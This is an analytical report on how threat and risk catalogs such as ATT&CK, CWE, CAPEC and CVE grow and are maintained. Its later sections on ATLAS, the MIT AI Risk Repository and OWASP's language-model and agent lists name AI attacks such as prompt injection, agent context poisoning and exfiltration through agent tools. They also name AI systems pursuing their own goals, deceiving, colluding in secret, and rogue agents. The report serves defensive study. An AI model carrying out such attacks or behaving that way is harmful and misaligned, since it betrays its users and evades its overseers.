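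In general, the broader a catalog's categories, the more slowly it grows and the less a defender learns from each entry. Comparing different catalogs is only a rough test of this, because their editors, subjects and admission rules also differ. CWE has more entries than ATT&CK and still grows more slowly. Comparing levels within ATT&CK removes most of those differences. From version 12 to version 20, the number of sub-techniques rose by 4.5% a year, techniques by 4.1% and tactics by 1.7%. The broader levels grew more slowly, as expected, but the gap between techniques and sub-techniques is small and the rise in tactics came from splitting a single tactic.

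For the few people who run Kestra, the CVE record for its flaw is more useful than the broader catalog entries because it identifies a specific fix, installing version 1.3.7. The record is useless to anyone else. CWE-89 doesn't identify that fix, but it gives programmers a reason to keep database commands separate from user input in every program. "Injection" in the OWASP Top 10 covers this and many other mistakes, so it mainly helps managers decide what to train people on.

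MITRE gives similar advice about CWE's four levels, which from broadest to narrowest are Pillar, Class, Base and Variant. MITRE's *2025 key insights* recommends Base and Variant for recording the cause of a vulnerability, because they are specific enough to act on, and calls Pillars "rarely useful" for this purpose.

The OWASP Top 10 has become broader. Its 2025 edition assigns 248 CWE weaknesses to ten categories, an average of about 25 each, according to Information Security Buzz. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) reports that half of the categories now cover more than 30 weaknesses. NVISO also says the list began as a set of vulnerabilities for developers to fix immediately, and that OWASP now presents it primarily as an awareness document. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026) acknowledges that overlap among ten categories is almost unavoidable.

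The variety of cases can also grow quickly even when a broad catalog grows slowly. Cyentia's *The Evolving CVE Landscape* found that the number of different CWE weaknesses in a month's CVE records rose from 20 to more than 130 over a decade. Some of that increase is expected, because a month with more records will include more of the rare types. But a programmer who had prepared for only the 20 weaknesses of an early month would have missed much of what came later, even if CWE had gained no entries.

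### When a flat count means that editing has stopped

CAPEC and the OWASP Top 10 both show zero growth in the table, for different reasons. OWASP fixes the length of its list, so turnover is a better measure of change. Two of the ten categories in the 2025 edition, the first in four years, are new. Even this overstates how much is new, because one of them, Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions, groups 24 weaknesses that CWE already listed. Cyber Security News says these previously came under poor code quality.

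CAPEC has no fixed length, and its release history includes two quite different flat periods.

| Version | Patterns | New | Deprecated | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.11 | 512 | 3 | 5 | 138 |
| 3.0 (2018) | 519 | 21 | 10 | 228 |
| 3.2 | 517 | 2 | 4 | 125 |
| 3.4 (December 2020) | 527 | | | |
| 3.9 (January 2023) | 559 | | | |

The total rose by only five from version 2.11 to version 3.2, but MITRE updated about a quarter of the patterns in version 3.2 and more than two-fifths in version 3.0, which also brought a major change to the data format (MITRE, 2018). The catalog then grew faster, gaining 32 patterns in the next two years, or about 15 a year, to reach the 527 that MITRE's *News & Events* (2020) gives for version 3.4.

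MITRE has released no new version of CAPEC since January 2023, and CAPEC's home page directs people who want to join related discussions to the CWE website. At 15 new patterns a year, CAPEC would have gained over 50 more by September 2026. Attackers probably kept inventing patterns after MITRE stopped publishing them, so the zero in the table is best read as missing data.

CWE version 4.20 also added nothing, but there the editors had clearly been busy. MITRE made major changes to 128 entries in April 2026, and six months later it released 16 new weaknesses. An analyst who finds a flat count can check four things to tell the two situations apart:

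1. *The date of the last release.* A gap much longer than the catalog's usual interval suggests that editing has stopped.
2. *Changes to the text.* Substantial revisions show that someone is still reading the entries. The number of changed entries can mislead, however. MITRE reports major changes to 1,179 entries in CWE 5.0, probably because that version introduced a new data format, so it is better to read a sample.
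3. *The queue of proposals.* MITRE's *News & Events* (2025) announced that anyone can now follow CWE submissions through a public repository. If editors keep answering proposals and turning them down, a flat count reflects their decisions. If proposals go unanswered, nobody may be making any.
4. *Later attacks.* The frozen-version test works for any catalog. If attacks from after the last release all fit existing entries without stretching, then the flat count has done little harm.

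The fourth check matters most to a defender, because a neglected catalog can still be adequate. CAPEC's old pattern for SQL injection fits the Kestra flaw well, even though MITRE published the last version of CAPEC three years before the flaw became public. Prompt injection is a more promising place to look for a gap. A coder would have to decide whether CAPEC's general patterns for injecting commands describe an attack on a language model. CWE's editors made a similar decision in July 2024 and reversed it in November.

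### New areas outside the Enterprise matrix

MITRE has also created separate matrices for some new areas, such as ATLAS for attacks on AI systems. SecurityWeek describes two more. AADAPT covers weaknesses in payments made with digital assets such as cryptocurrency, and the Embedded Systems Threat Matrix is for organisations that protect critical embedded systems, the small computers built into other equipment. The count of 706 Enterprise entries excludes growth in techniques that MITRE lists only in these matrices.

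A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that between autumn 2024 and autumn 2026 a separate matrix opened with 60 entries, 20 of which repeated Enterprise techniques. A company that needed both lists would have 40 entries to add to its total:

> growth in both together = (746 ÷ 656)^(1/2) − 1 = 6.6% a year

The rate for Enterprise alone is 3.7%. As with a new ATT&CK platform, though, many of the matrix's first entries would probably describe behaviour from earlier years, so later additions are better evidence of change.

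MITRE can also merge separate material into the Enterprise matrix, as it did with PRE-ATT&CK in 2020. If it did the same with AADAPT, the Enterprise count would jump, and it would understate growth in the years before the merger. To avoid this, an analyst should decide which systems the estimate is for before counting techniques. A bank that handles cryptocurrency would include AADAPT from the start and count each technique shared by both matrices only once. A law firm with ordinary office computers could leave AADAPT out.

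## What it takes to keep a catalog current

CAPEC's count has stayed flat since January 2023 because MITRE stopped releasing new versions. MITRE has kept ATT&CK going for more than a decade, which takes staff, money and an organisation that can settle arguments about what belongs in it. Users also have to do the work to adopt each new version before it helps them.

### The work behind a release

MITRE accepts proposals all year and asks contributors to search the catalog before sending one. It uses many proposals to strengthen existing entries instead of creating new ones, and it warns that it may not answer everyone. In an older copy of its page for contributors, MITRE promised a reply in about a week, so the staff probably now get more proposals than they have time to handle.

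The staff then review the evidence, decide whether the behaviour needs its own entry and write the text. New entries are only part of the writing. Adam Pennington, who leads ATT&CK, says in MITRE's *New threat detection taxonomy in ATT&CK framework* that the bulk of the work in any release is updating and adding to techniques, defensive measures and the records of groups, software and campaigns. The totals for the two releases of 2026 give an idea of the mix:

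| What MITRE maintains | Version 19 | Version 20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise entries | 697 | 706 | +9 |
| Industrial entries | 97 | 104 | +7 |
| Hacking groups | 178 | 182 | +4 |
| Pieces of software | 949 | 971 | +22 |
| Campaigns | 59 | 61 | +2 |
| Industrial analytics | 96 | 302 | +206 |

An analytic describes what to look for in a system's records to detect a technique. The number of analytics for industrial systems tripled in six months, which a count of entries would not show. Some of the increase may come from dividing older analytics, because MITRE also added platform and equipment details to its detection advice for those systems.

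Between the main releases, MITRE publishes smaller ones, such as version 19.2 in August 2026. MITRE's *August 2026 Enterprise Updates* (2026) includes patches, which are corrections too small to change an entry's own version number. These smaller releases fix mistakes sooner, but MITRE usually waits until April or October to add a newly discovered attack.

### Who contributes, pays and decides

MITRE credits several hundred people and organisations with contributing to ATT&CK. Its notes list 60 contributors for version 19 and 12 for version 20, with four on both lists. MITRE reissued many old entries under new numbers in version 19 and may have credited their original contributors again, so the drop doesn't prove that interest is falling.

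Companies can also donate. MITRE's *Benefactors Program* offers donors public recognition and briefings with the ATT&CK leadership, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Benefactor Program* describes the donations as charitable giving. Neither gives amounts, and MITRE doesn't appear to publish a budget or staff count for ATT&CK, so it is hard to say what a similar catalog would cost to run.

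MITRE makes the final decisions. The Advisory Council it formed in February 2026 advises on strategy, content, methods and quality standards, but MITRE promises only to consider its recommendations. Two of the 12 members work for MITRE. Six work for companies that sell security products or services, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Tidal Cyber. The other four come from the bank JPMorgan Chase, the hospital company HCA Healthcare, Purdue University and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

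The security companies know a lot about current attacks, but they have to adapt their products whenever MITRE reorganises the catalog, which gives them a reason to prefer fewer changes. If MITRE neglected ATT&CK, the council could object but could not appoint another editor.

### The CVE contract scare of April 2025

CVE, the catalog of individual vulnerabilities, came within a day of losing its funding. MITRE runs it under a $57.8 million contract with CISA that was due to expire on 16 April 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025). MITRE said the website would stay up but would list no new vulnerabilities after that date, as KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported. On the evening of 15 April, CISA used an option to extend the contract by 11 months, according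 to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*.

The extension left the programme with a single funder. Two weeks later, CVE board member Kent Landfield said other organisations had asked how they could help pay (Livesay, 2025, *Nonprofit foundation seeks to ensure funding for vulnerability database amid CISA turbulence*). Board members had set up the CVE Foundation to look for other ways to fund the catalog. The European Union's cybersecurity agency has since launched its own system for identifying vulnerabilities.

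By January 2026, CVE's board had heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", when the extension ran out. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract. According to its sources, the money now seems to come from a protected line in CISA's budget, whereas CVE previously competed for leftover funds. Outsiders can't check how secure this is, because MITRE has refused to show the contract even to the board.

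In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a plan to use the annual defence bill to put CISA's role in the cyber vulnerability programme into law (*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). That might make the programme harder to abandon, but in August officials warned that rigid rules could make it harder to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

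Keeping CVE current would take more than secure funding. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and CISA now wants to focus on the quality of records, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026). In IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026), Eylam Milner, whose company assigns CVE numbers, says some vulnerabilities get a number almost immediately while others wait weeks or months.

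### Whether ATT&CK has the same weakness

No public evidence shows that ATT&CK relied on the contract that nearly lapsed. *How CISA funding cuts will impact your dependence on MITRE ATT&CK* (2026), a blog post by the security company Delinea, says the contract covered CVE and CWE and that there were no public reports of cuts to ATT&CK. MITRE released version 18 on 28 October 2025, during a six-week government shutdown in which CISA kept about 889 of its 2,540 employees at work. This suggests that ATT&CK is somewhat independent of CISA, although the money for that release may have arrived before the shutdown.

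Delinea still thinks ATT&CK is exposed to the same kind of risk, because it needs full-time analysts and a federally funded research centre maintains it. This is an outsider's inference, and testing it would require MITRE's accounts. Donations may offer some protection, depending on their size.

A gap in funding would at least do its damage more slowly. SC Media cites a forecast of about 96,000 new CVE records for 2026. At that rate, and at ATT&CK's average growth since version 12, each month without new content would cost:

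> CVE: 96,000 ÷ 12 = about 8,000 missing vulnerabilities
>
> ATT&CK Enterprise: 28 ÷ 12 = about 2 missing entries

MITRE would have more time to find other funding for ATT&CK. But users might take longer to notice that updates had stopped, so there would be less public pressure to rescue the catalog.

### Publishing a version does not update its users

*Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) points out that tools built on ATT&CK usually stay tied to the version that was current when they were developed. The split of Defense Evasion in version 19 added no new attacker behaviour, but it shows how much work an update can involve.

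Security teams write detection rules, which raise an alert when a system's records match a suspicious pattern. They label the rules with ATT&CK IDs to track which techniques they can detect. MITRE explained the split in March 2026 and published transition guidance with the release. It also provided a crosswalk, a file that matches old IDs to new ones. According to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, the crosswalk lists the techniques that MITRE moved, revoked or merged, and most techniques kept their IDs and only changed tactic.

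The crosswalk couldn't settle every case. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* gives customers of that security company these instructions:

| Old label on a rule | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|
| T1562, T1562.001 or T1562.006 | Replace it with T1685 |
| Any other sub-technique of T1562 | Replace it with the reissued ID |
| Defense Evasion, TA0005 | Decide whether the behaviour hides from defences (Stealth) or disables them (Defense Impairment), and check whether it now belongs under another tactic |

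Elastic updated the rules it supplies, but customers had to relabel their own by hand. For rules labelled only with the old tactic, someone had to read each one and decide how to relabel it.

Stealth kept Defense Evasion's ID, TA0005, and Elastic's stored alerts keep their original labels, so a search for that ID can return both old Defense Evasion alerts and new Stealth alerts. Suppose a company gets 100 Defense Evasion alerts a month, 60 for hiding and 40 for disabling defences. After it relabels its rules, its monthly count for TA0005 drops from 100 to 60. A manager could easily conclude that the company's defences had improved, even though attackers had changed nothing.

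Some users didn't have version 19. In *Cortex XDR MITRE ATT&CK v16* (2026), a post on Palo Alto Networks' customer forum, a user says the company's support staff had confirmed that its detection product used version 16. As far as the user could tell, it still did after version 19 came out, even though the company's own researchers were sending out reports that used version 19's labels. To write a rule for Defense Impairment, the user had to put it in the old evasion category or leave the label blank.

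The user asked Palo Alto Networks to consider a regular schedule, such as adopting each version "within 90 days" of its release. The post is one customer's account and partly relies on what the product's menus showed. If it is right, the delay for the ClickFix entry would have been:

> first observed use to version 17 = 417 days
>
> version 17 to version 19, with the entry still missing from the product = 371 days
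>
> total = 788 days

The vendor's delay would have nearly doubled the wait. With a 90-day commitment, the total would have been at most 507 days. The product might still have detected ClickFix in the meantime, since a rule can work without the right label, but the customer's records would not have shown the technique as covered.

Reference material falls behind too. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense maps ATT&CK entries to the security controls in NIST's SP 800-53. Open Security Architecture's *MITRE ATT&CK and SP 800-53* found that 144 of version 20's 706 Enterprise entries, or 20%, were not in that mapping. Some of the 144 may be old behaviours with new IDs, but anyone looking them up by ID would still find no controls for them.

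### Tools for tracking changes

MITRE publishes a detailed changelog with each release, showing the old and new value of each changed field, even the names of credited contributors. Someone who has matched security controls to ATT&CK can upload the file of matches to the Mappings Editor and choose a newer version of ATT&CK. The editor then uses the changelogs from ATT&CK Sync to flag every match affected by a change to a technique's ID, name, description or defensive measures. Bergeron and Robbins report that seven organisations, including Microsoft, Citigroup and Verizon Business, worked with the Center on these upgrades.

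These tools make it faster to find what has changed, but a person still has to decide whether a match is right under the new text. Delinea suggests treating ATT&CK like software that other systems depend on. A company would record which version it uses, save a copy and review each release before adopting it. It could also create its own IDs for behaviours that ATT&CK doesn't list yet. This advice is sensible for a company with the staff to follow it, though private IDs make it harder to compare findings with others.

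### Speed against stability

The case for frequent releases is that attackers adopt new behaviours between the April and October updates. Until a behaviour has an entry, analysts have to put it under an old one or invent a name. Delinea expects that if updates slowed, vendors would be tempted to create their own technique IDs, and defenders would have to translate between them. A catalog that changes too slowly could therefore lose its value as a common vocabulary.

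The case for stability is that thousands of users may have to adapt to each change MITRE makes. If a reorganisation left a thousand companies with 40 rules each to relabel, at 15 minutes per rule, the work would take ten hours per company and 10,000 hours in total. Changes also disrupt searches and comparisons over time. In version 16, for example, MITRE removed the platforms Azure AD, Office 365 and Google Workspace, so a filter that used those names would find nothing in the new data.

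More frequent releases would also save less time than one might expect. If MITRE finishes entries at a steady pace, each one waits half the interval between releases on average:

> average wait with a release every six months = about 91 days
>
> average wait with a release every month = about 15 days
>
> time saved = about 76 days

That is less than a fifth of the median listing lag, which was at least 417 days in the small sample. MITRE created the ClickFix entry only 35 days before releasing version 17. Most of the delay came earlier, before anyone had reported the behaviour or before MITRE had written an entry. Still, an earlier deadline might have prompted MITRE to write the entry sooner.

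Adding an entry doesn't usually break anything, because existing labels stay valid. Renumbering, merging or splitting entries can make those labels wrong, as can giving an old ID a new meaning. MITRE could publish additions every month or quarter and limit reorganisations to one date a year, announced well in advance.

MITRE could use version numbers to show users which ATT&CK releases may break what they have built. Under semantic versioning, a common software convention, the major number rises only for such releases. ATT&CK's major number rose for version 19, which revoked many entries, and again for version 20, whose notes have no section for revoked Enterprise techniques. MITRE has already adopted semantic versioning for Workbench, its software for managing and extending copies of the catalog, according to Robertson and Pennington's announcement of version 17.

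### A checklist for a living catalog

These conditions apply to any catalog that people use for planning. ATT&CK has a good changelog, but its weakest point is getting users to update, which MITRE can't do alone.

| Condition | What to look for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| An owner | A named organisation that makes the final decisions | The last release is much older than the usual interval |
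| Funding | Money committed well beyond the next release, preferably from several sources | One contract pays for everything and is about to end |
| An admission rule | A written standard of evidence, with a date for every change to it | Official documents give different standards |
| A public changelog | Separate lists of additions, removals and rewritten entries | The owner announces only a new total |
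| Stable IDs | One permanent meaning for each ID, and a crosswalk when an ID is retired | An old ID returns with a new meaning |
| A route for outside submissions | Clear instructions and a reply within a stated time | Contributors hear nothing |
| Users who update | A deadline for adopting each version, and reports that name the version used | A vendor claims "90% coverage" without saying of which version |

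## Measuring catalogs of AI attacks and AI risks

MITRE's ATLAS catalog (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) covers attacks on AI systems and, like ATT&CK, organizes them into tactics, techniques and sub-techniques. The number of entries in ATLAS grew by about 25% a year from 2021 to 2025, compared with 4.4% for ATT&CK's Enterprise domain since version 12. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks described in other people's reports, grew by about 80% a year. Neither figure measures how quickly new dangers appear, because ATLAS is still young and the MIT database counts what documents mention.

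### ATLAS from 2021 to 2026

MITRE (2021) launched ATLAS in June 2021 with 47 entries. It took 14 of the 16 tactics, and several techniques, from version 9 of ATT&CK.

| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Entries | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | 47 | 13 |
| October 2021 | 30 | 17 | 47 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 112 | 33 |
| February 2026 (doubtful) | 84 | 56 | 140 | 42 |

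The first three rows come from MITRE's release notes, and they give two possible growth rates:

> growth over 47 months from October 2021 = (112 ÷ 47)^(12/47) − 1 = 25% a year
>
> growth over 51 months from June 2021 = (112 ÷ 47)^(12/51) − 1 = 23% a year

The lower rate is slightly fairer, because MITRE added two case studies but no entries between June and October 2021. Both percentages look large partly because the catalog started small. ATLAS gained 65 entries in just over four years, or about 15 a year, while ATT&CK Enterprise gains about 28.

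The last row comes from *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an explainer on an independent website, and other sources cast doubt on it. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives the same total of 84 techniques for a November 2025 release. *MITRE Corporation*, a profile on another website, also gives a total of 84, even though it says that MITRE added at least 18 techniques in January 2026 and more in February. The two sites may date the same additions differently, since going from 66 techniques to 84 is also an increase of 18. But the profile lists a February case study numbered 50, when there were supposedly only 42 case studies. MITRE may have skipped or retired some numbers, but it seems more likely that the totals are out of date and ATLAS now has more than 140 entries.

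MITRE's data files would settle the question, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows that their public repository includes a changelog.

ATT&CK grew about as fast when it was young. It went from 96 techniques in May 2015 to 266 in October 2019:

> growth over 53 months = (266 ÷ 96)^(12/53) − 1 = 26% a year

In roughly their first four years, ATT&CK grew by 26% a year and ATLAS by 23%. This suggests that age explains much of the difference between the two catalogs today. But this is only one comparison, and both catalogs were also widening their scope, ATT&CK to Mac, Linux and the cloud, and ATLAS to AI agents.

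### How much of ATLAS's growth is new

The notes for September 2025 name 15 added entries, so these can be given provisional codes from the scheme used for ATT&CK. MITRE developed the entries with the security company Zenity. Nearly all concern AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. Some involve retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents before it answers.

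| Added entries | Number | Provisional code |
|---|---|---|
| RAG Credential Harvesting, Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | 2 | New platform |
| Discover AI Agent Configuration and three sub-techniques | 4 | New platform |
| Data from AI Services and two sub-techniques | 3 | New platform |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | 1 | New platform |
| LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered | 1 | Reorganised |
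| AI Agent Context Poisoning and two sub-techniques | 3 | Undetermined |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | 1 | Undetermined |

Ten of the 15 describe things attackers have long done to other systems, such as looking for stored passwords, studying how a machine is set up, collecting data and sending it out. The best candidate for a new behaviour is context poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in an agent's memory or conversation to influence what the agent does later. A coder would still have to find an attack with a known date and read the older entries on prompt injection before choosing a code.

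When ATT&CK added ESXi as a platform, the additions mostly filled an old gap. Much of ATLAS's growth instead reflects new targets for old methods, which defenders do need to know about. For example, few companies used AI agents in 2021, so attackers had few agents to steal passwords from.

In the same release, MITRE also renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation, so an entry about chatbot add-ons became one about any tool an agent can use. The count doesn't reflect this change because the total stayed the same.

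A catalog's growth also depends on how much work goes into it. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits one project, Secure AI, with helping to produce more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The project began in 2024, and 16 organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and five banks, contributed to the phase that ended in April 2026. If ATLAS had about 140 entries by then, roughly a third of them came through this project. Without it, some of the techniques might have waited years for an entry, even if attackers had behaved the same way.

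A single investigation can also change the total. In February 2026, MITRE examined OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and added seven techniques as a result, according to *MITRE Corporation*. Even a very insecure agent adds nothing to the count if nobody investigates it. ATLAS can respond faster than ATT&CK because it now has a process for rapid reports on investigations like this one and publishes a release every month.

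Some of ATLAS's additions were already in ATT&CK, such as Escape to Host, which ATLAS gained in February 2026.

### What the maturity labels change

ATT&CK's current admission rule requires use by real attackers. ATLAS also accepts attacks that only researchers have carried out, and since September 2025 its data have included a label for the strength of the evidence. MITRE defines three levels:

- *Feasible* techniques have worked in research or in an academic setting.
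- *Demonstrated* techniques have worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- *Realized* techniques have appeared in a real incident, in which an attacker used them against an AI system.

ATLAS can therefore list a technique before criminals use it, which would make the listing lag negative. If researchers published an attack in January, MITRE listed it in March and criminals first used it in September, the lag would be minus six months. For defenders, this is an advantage over ATT&CK. It also means that ATLAS's total can grow because researchers are publishing more, even if attackers do nothing different.

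The total can also stay flat while the danger grows. Suppose a catalog has 100 entries, 30 of them realized, and compare two possible years:

| | Start of year | After a year of research | After a year of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | | Researchers publish 20 new techniques, and attackers take up 3 old ones | Researchers publish nothing, and attackers take up 12 old ones |
| All entries | 100 | 120 | 100 |
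| Realized entries | 30 | 33 | 42 |
| Growth in all entries | | 20% | 0% |
| Growth in realized entries | | 10% | 40% |

Only realized entries in ATLAS are comparable with ATT&CK's, so any measure of ATLAS's growth should count them separately. Someone who looked only at the total number of entries would worry about the wrong year. Cunningham and Dotter report that the ATLAS website now has a filter for maturity, which makes realized entries easy to find.

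The labels also make it possible to measure how often research turns into crime:

> yearly conversion rate = entries that became realized during the year ÷ entries that were not realized at its start

In the year of attacks this is 12 ÷ 70, or 17%. With a few years of such figures, a defender could judge how seriously to take a new laboratory demonstration. An analyst would need to save the labels from each release, because the current file shows only an entry's present level. The analyst would also need to check the date of the incident behind each change, since MITRE may raise a label after finding an old report. Because victims seldom publish attacks, criminals are probably already using some of the attacks labeled "feasible".

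### What the MIT AI Risk Repository counts

ATLAS covers deliberate attacks on AI systems. The MIT AI Risk Repository is much broader, including discrimination, job losses, pollution and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues compiled it from existing lists of AI risks (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2026).

They searched academic databases in April 2024 and, with additions from reference lists and experts, collected 17,288 records. Using software that predicted which records were relevant, they screened 7,945, read 91 in full and kept 43. To be kept, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks and apply to more than one location and industry. They then copied out every category and subcategory of risk in each document, keeping the original wording as far as possible. This produced 777 risks.

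| Version | Documents | Risks | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (August 2024) | 43 | 777 | 23 |
| 2 (December 2024) | 56 | over 1,000 | 23 |
| 3 (April 2025) | 65 | over 1,600 | 24 |
| 4 (December 2025) | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

The subdomains are the team's own categories, such as "False or misleading information", and they sit within seven broad domains. The growth rates of the risks and the subdomains are very different:

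> growth in risks over 16 months = (1,725 ÷ 777)^(12/16) − 1 = 82% a year
>
> growth in subdomains over 16 months = (24 ÷ 23)^(12/16) − 1 = 3% a year

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) says version 4 added about 200 risks, but the total rose by fewer than 125, from over 1,600 to 1,725. The team may have removed some older entries or rounded generously. The total of 1,725 is safer to use because it comes from the published paper.

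The 1,725 risks are statements in documents. If a warning that AI systems leak private data appears in ten reports, the database gains ten entries, even if the reports are about the same leak or no actual leak. There is considerable repetition, since unfair discrimination appears in 63% of the documents and loss of privacy in 56%. Three of the documents are papers from 2021, 2022 and 2023 with the same lead author, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind. The database also counts a category separately from its subcategories. The total includes 87 items that Slattery and colleagues decided did not meet their definition of a risk, such as a heading on regulation that didn't explain the danger.

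The total also depends on how finely each source document divides its risks. The first 43 documents supplied an average of 18 risks each, while the nine in version 3 supplied about 67 each. One version 2 document, Zeng and colleagues' comparison of government and company policies, has more than 300 categories. Version 2 added only about 300 risks from 13 documents, so the team must not have used that paper's finest level of detail. Using it could have raised the total by a few hundred more without any change in the actual risks.

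At least six of the 13 documents added in version 2 came out before 2024, including one from 2018. In the terms used for ATT&CK, the team had listed them late.

### Testing the categories for saturation

A list of categories is saturated when new material stops requiring new categories. The frozen-version test can check for this, with statements about risk in place of attacker actions:

> share that does not fit = later items that need a new category ÷ later items classified

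Slattery and colleagues started from the categories in Weidinger's 2022 paper, revised them in stages, and recorded how they changed. Their record provides most of the figures needed for this test, although they did not set out to run it.

| Risks classified | Subcategories afterwards | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | The starting list |
| The first 100 | 24 | A new domain for the failures and safety of AI systems, and new subcategories for security attacks, competition between developers and governance failure |
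| The next 100 | 22 | Merged and renamed subcategories; autonomous weapons lost their separate place |
| The remaining 577 | 23 | "AI pursuing its own goals" split in two, with dangerous capabilities as the new half |
| About 948 in later versions | 24 | A new subdomain for risks from several AI systems interacting |

The categories changed a lot during the first 200 risks and very little afterwards. The next 577 led to only one split, which rearranged material the list already covered. The following 948 led to one addition, multi-agent risks, which include AI systems that secretly cooperate and failures that spread from one system to another.

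The multi-agent subdomain can be used to estimate how many of the later risks fell outside the 2024 categories. It contains about 3% of all classified risks, all from five documents that the team added in versions 3 and 4.

> later risks = 1,725 − 777 = 948
>
> later risks classified, at the overall rate of 87% = 828
>
> multi-agent risks = 3% of 1,506 classified risks = 45
>
> share that does not fit = 45 ÷ 828 = 5%

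About 95% of the later risks fitted a subdomain that existed in 2024. The 2024 list lacks one of 24 subdomains, or 4%, which is close to the roughly 5% of later risks that did not fit.

Reading the documents in the order they entered the database also shows the repetition. The first nine together touch on 22 of the 24 subdomains, and the eleventh adds unequal performance across groups. The next 49 add none, and the 61st adds the last one, multi-agent risks. No document covers all 24, and the median document covers only eight, so a company that planned from one typical list would miss two-thirds of the subdomains.

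These results are weaker evidence of saturation than they look. A single author copied and classified the risks for version 2 and later, according to a report by the MIT AI Risk Repository (2025). When a risk touched on several subdomains, that person chose the most suitable one. An awkward case can therefore easily end up under the nearest heading, as with Anthropic's mapping of banned accounts. The team measured how often two people agreed on which documents to include, but not on how to classify risks.

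Coghlan and Parker's 2023 paper is about harm to animals from AI, including deliberate cruelty and practices that society accepts. The list's editors put the paper's risks under "Environmental harm", whose description mentions the energy use of data centres and the materials in AI hardware. Other editors might have created a subdomain for animals, and the 2024 list would then have failed the test one version sooner.

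The 13% of risks that nobody classified could also hide some misfits. If the later risks include their proportional share, that is about 120. In the worst case, all of them needed a new category:

> upper limit on the share that does not fit = (45 + 120) ÷ 948 = 17%

The true figure is probably much closer to 5%, since the team left out most of these for being too vague or not describing a risk. An outside coder could settle this by reading the 120.

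The choice of documents also favours a finding of saturation. After registering its study plan, the team decided to exclude documents about a single category of risk, which are where a new category might appear first. The only subdomain added since 2024 draws heavily on an apparent exception to this rule, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues that covers only multi-agent risks. The team also hasn't repeated its database search since 2024, and later versions depend on suggestions from authors, experts and the public.

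Finally, the categories are very broad. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" includes deception, weapons, persuasion, political strategy, hacking and AI development. Nearly all of ATLAS's entries would fit into the single MIT subdomain for security attacks on AI systems. ATLAS more than doubled in four years, but the MIT subdomains would not have shown this growth. Such a saturated list is useful for checking that an organisation hasn't forgotten a whole area, but not for finding out what has changed within one.

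### OWASP's lists for language models and agents

Besides its web list, OWASP has a Top 10 for applications that use language models, with editions for 2023 and 2025. Two headings in the 2025 edition, System Prompt Leakage and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, have no clear predecessor. The second concerns how RAG systems store documents. Most of the other changed headings are renamed or broader versions of older ones. The latest web list also has two new headings out of ten, but that change took four years.

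In December 2025, OWASP released a separate Top 10 for AI agents. Most of its headings have a close relative in the list for language models:

| Agent list | Closest heading in the 2025 list for language models |
|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | Prompt Injection |
| Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Excessive Agency |
| Identity and Privilege Abuse | Excessive Agency |
| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Supply Chain |
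| Unexpected Code Execution | Improper Output Handling |
| Memory and Context Poisoning | Data and Model Poisoning |
| Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Misinformation, which includes relying too much on a model |
| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | None |
| Cascading Failures | None |
| Rogue Agents | None |

The matches are rough, and another coder might put Rogue Agents under Excessive Agency. But two of the three unmatched headings concern agents that affect one another, as does the one subdomain MIT added in 2025. Two groups with different methods noticed the same gap in the same year. They may have been reading the same research, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation, but it is better evidence of a real change than the length of either list.

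### Checking risks against incidents

The OWASP and MIT lists record what experts worry about, and they can be checked against incident databases, which record what has gone wrong. One such database is the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative says classifies reported incidents by risk domain, cause, severity and other features. The project's advice to users separates observed harms from predicted ones. Its *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes a website it built where researchers can see the risks and incidents in each subdomain side by side.

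Two documents in the risk repository already allow a simple comparison because their categories come from real cases. Li and colleagues used 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, and Stanley and Lettie used 135 involving chatbots. According to the coding by Slattery and colleagues, the categories from the 499 incidents cover 15 of the 24 subdomains, and those from the 135 cover six of those 15.

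| Subdomains that neither incident study covers | Why incidents might not show them |
|---|---|
| Power centralisation, competition between developers, governance failure, lack of transparency | They describe conditions that build up over time, and a news report rarely treats them as one event |
| AI welfare and rights | Nobody knows how to observe this harm |
| AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities, multi-agent risks | They could produce incidents, but may have been rare or hard to recognise in the period studied |
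| Security attacks on AI systems | Victims may keep them secret, or security firms may report them elsewhere |

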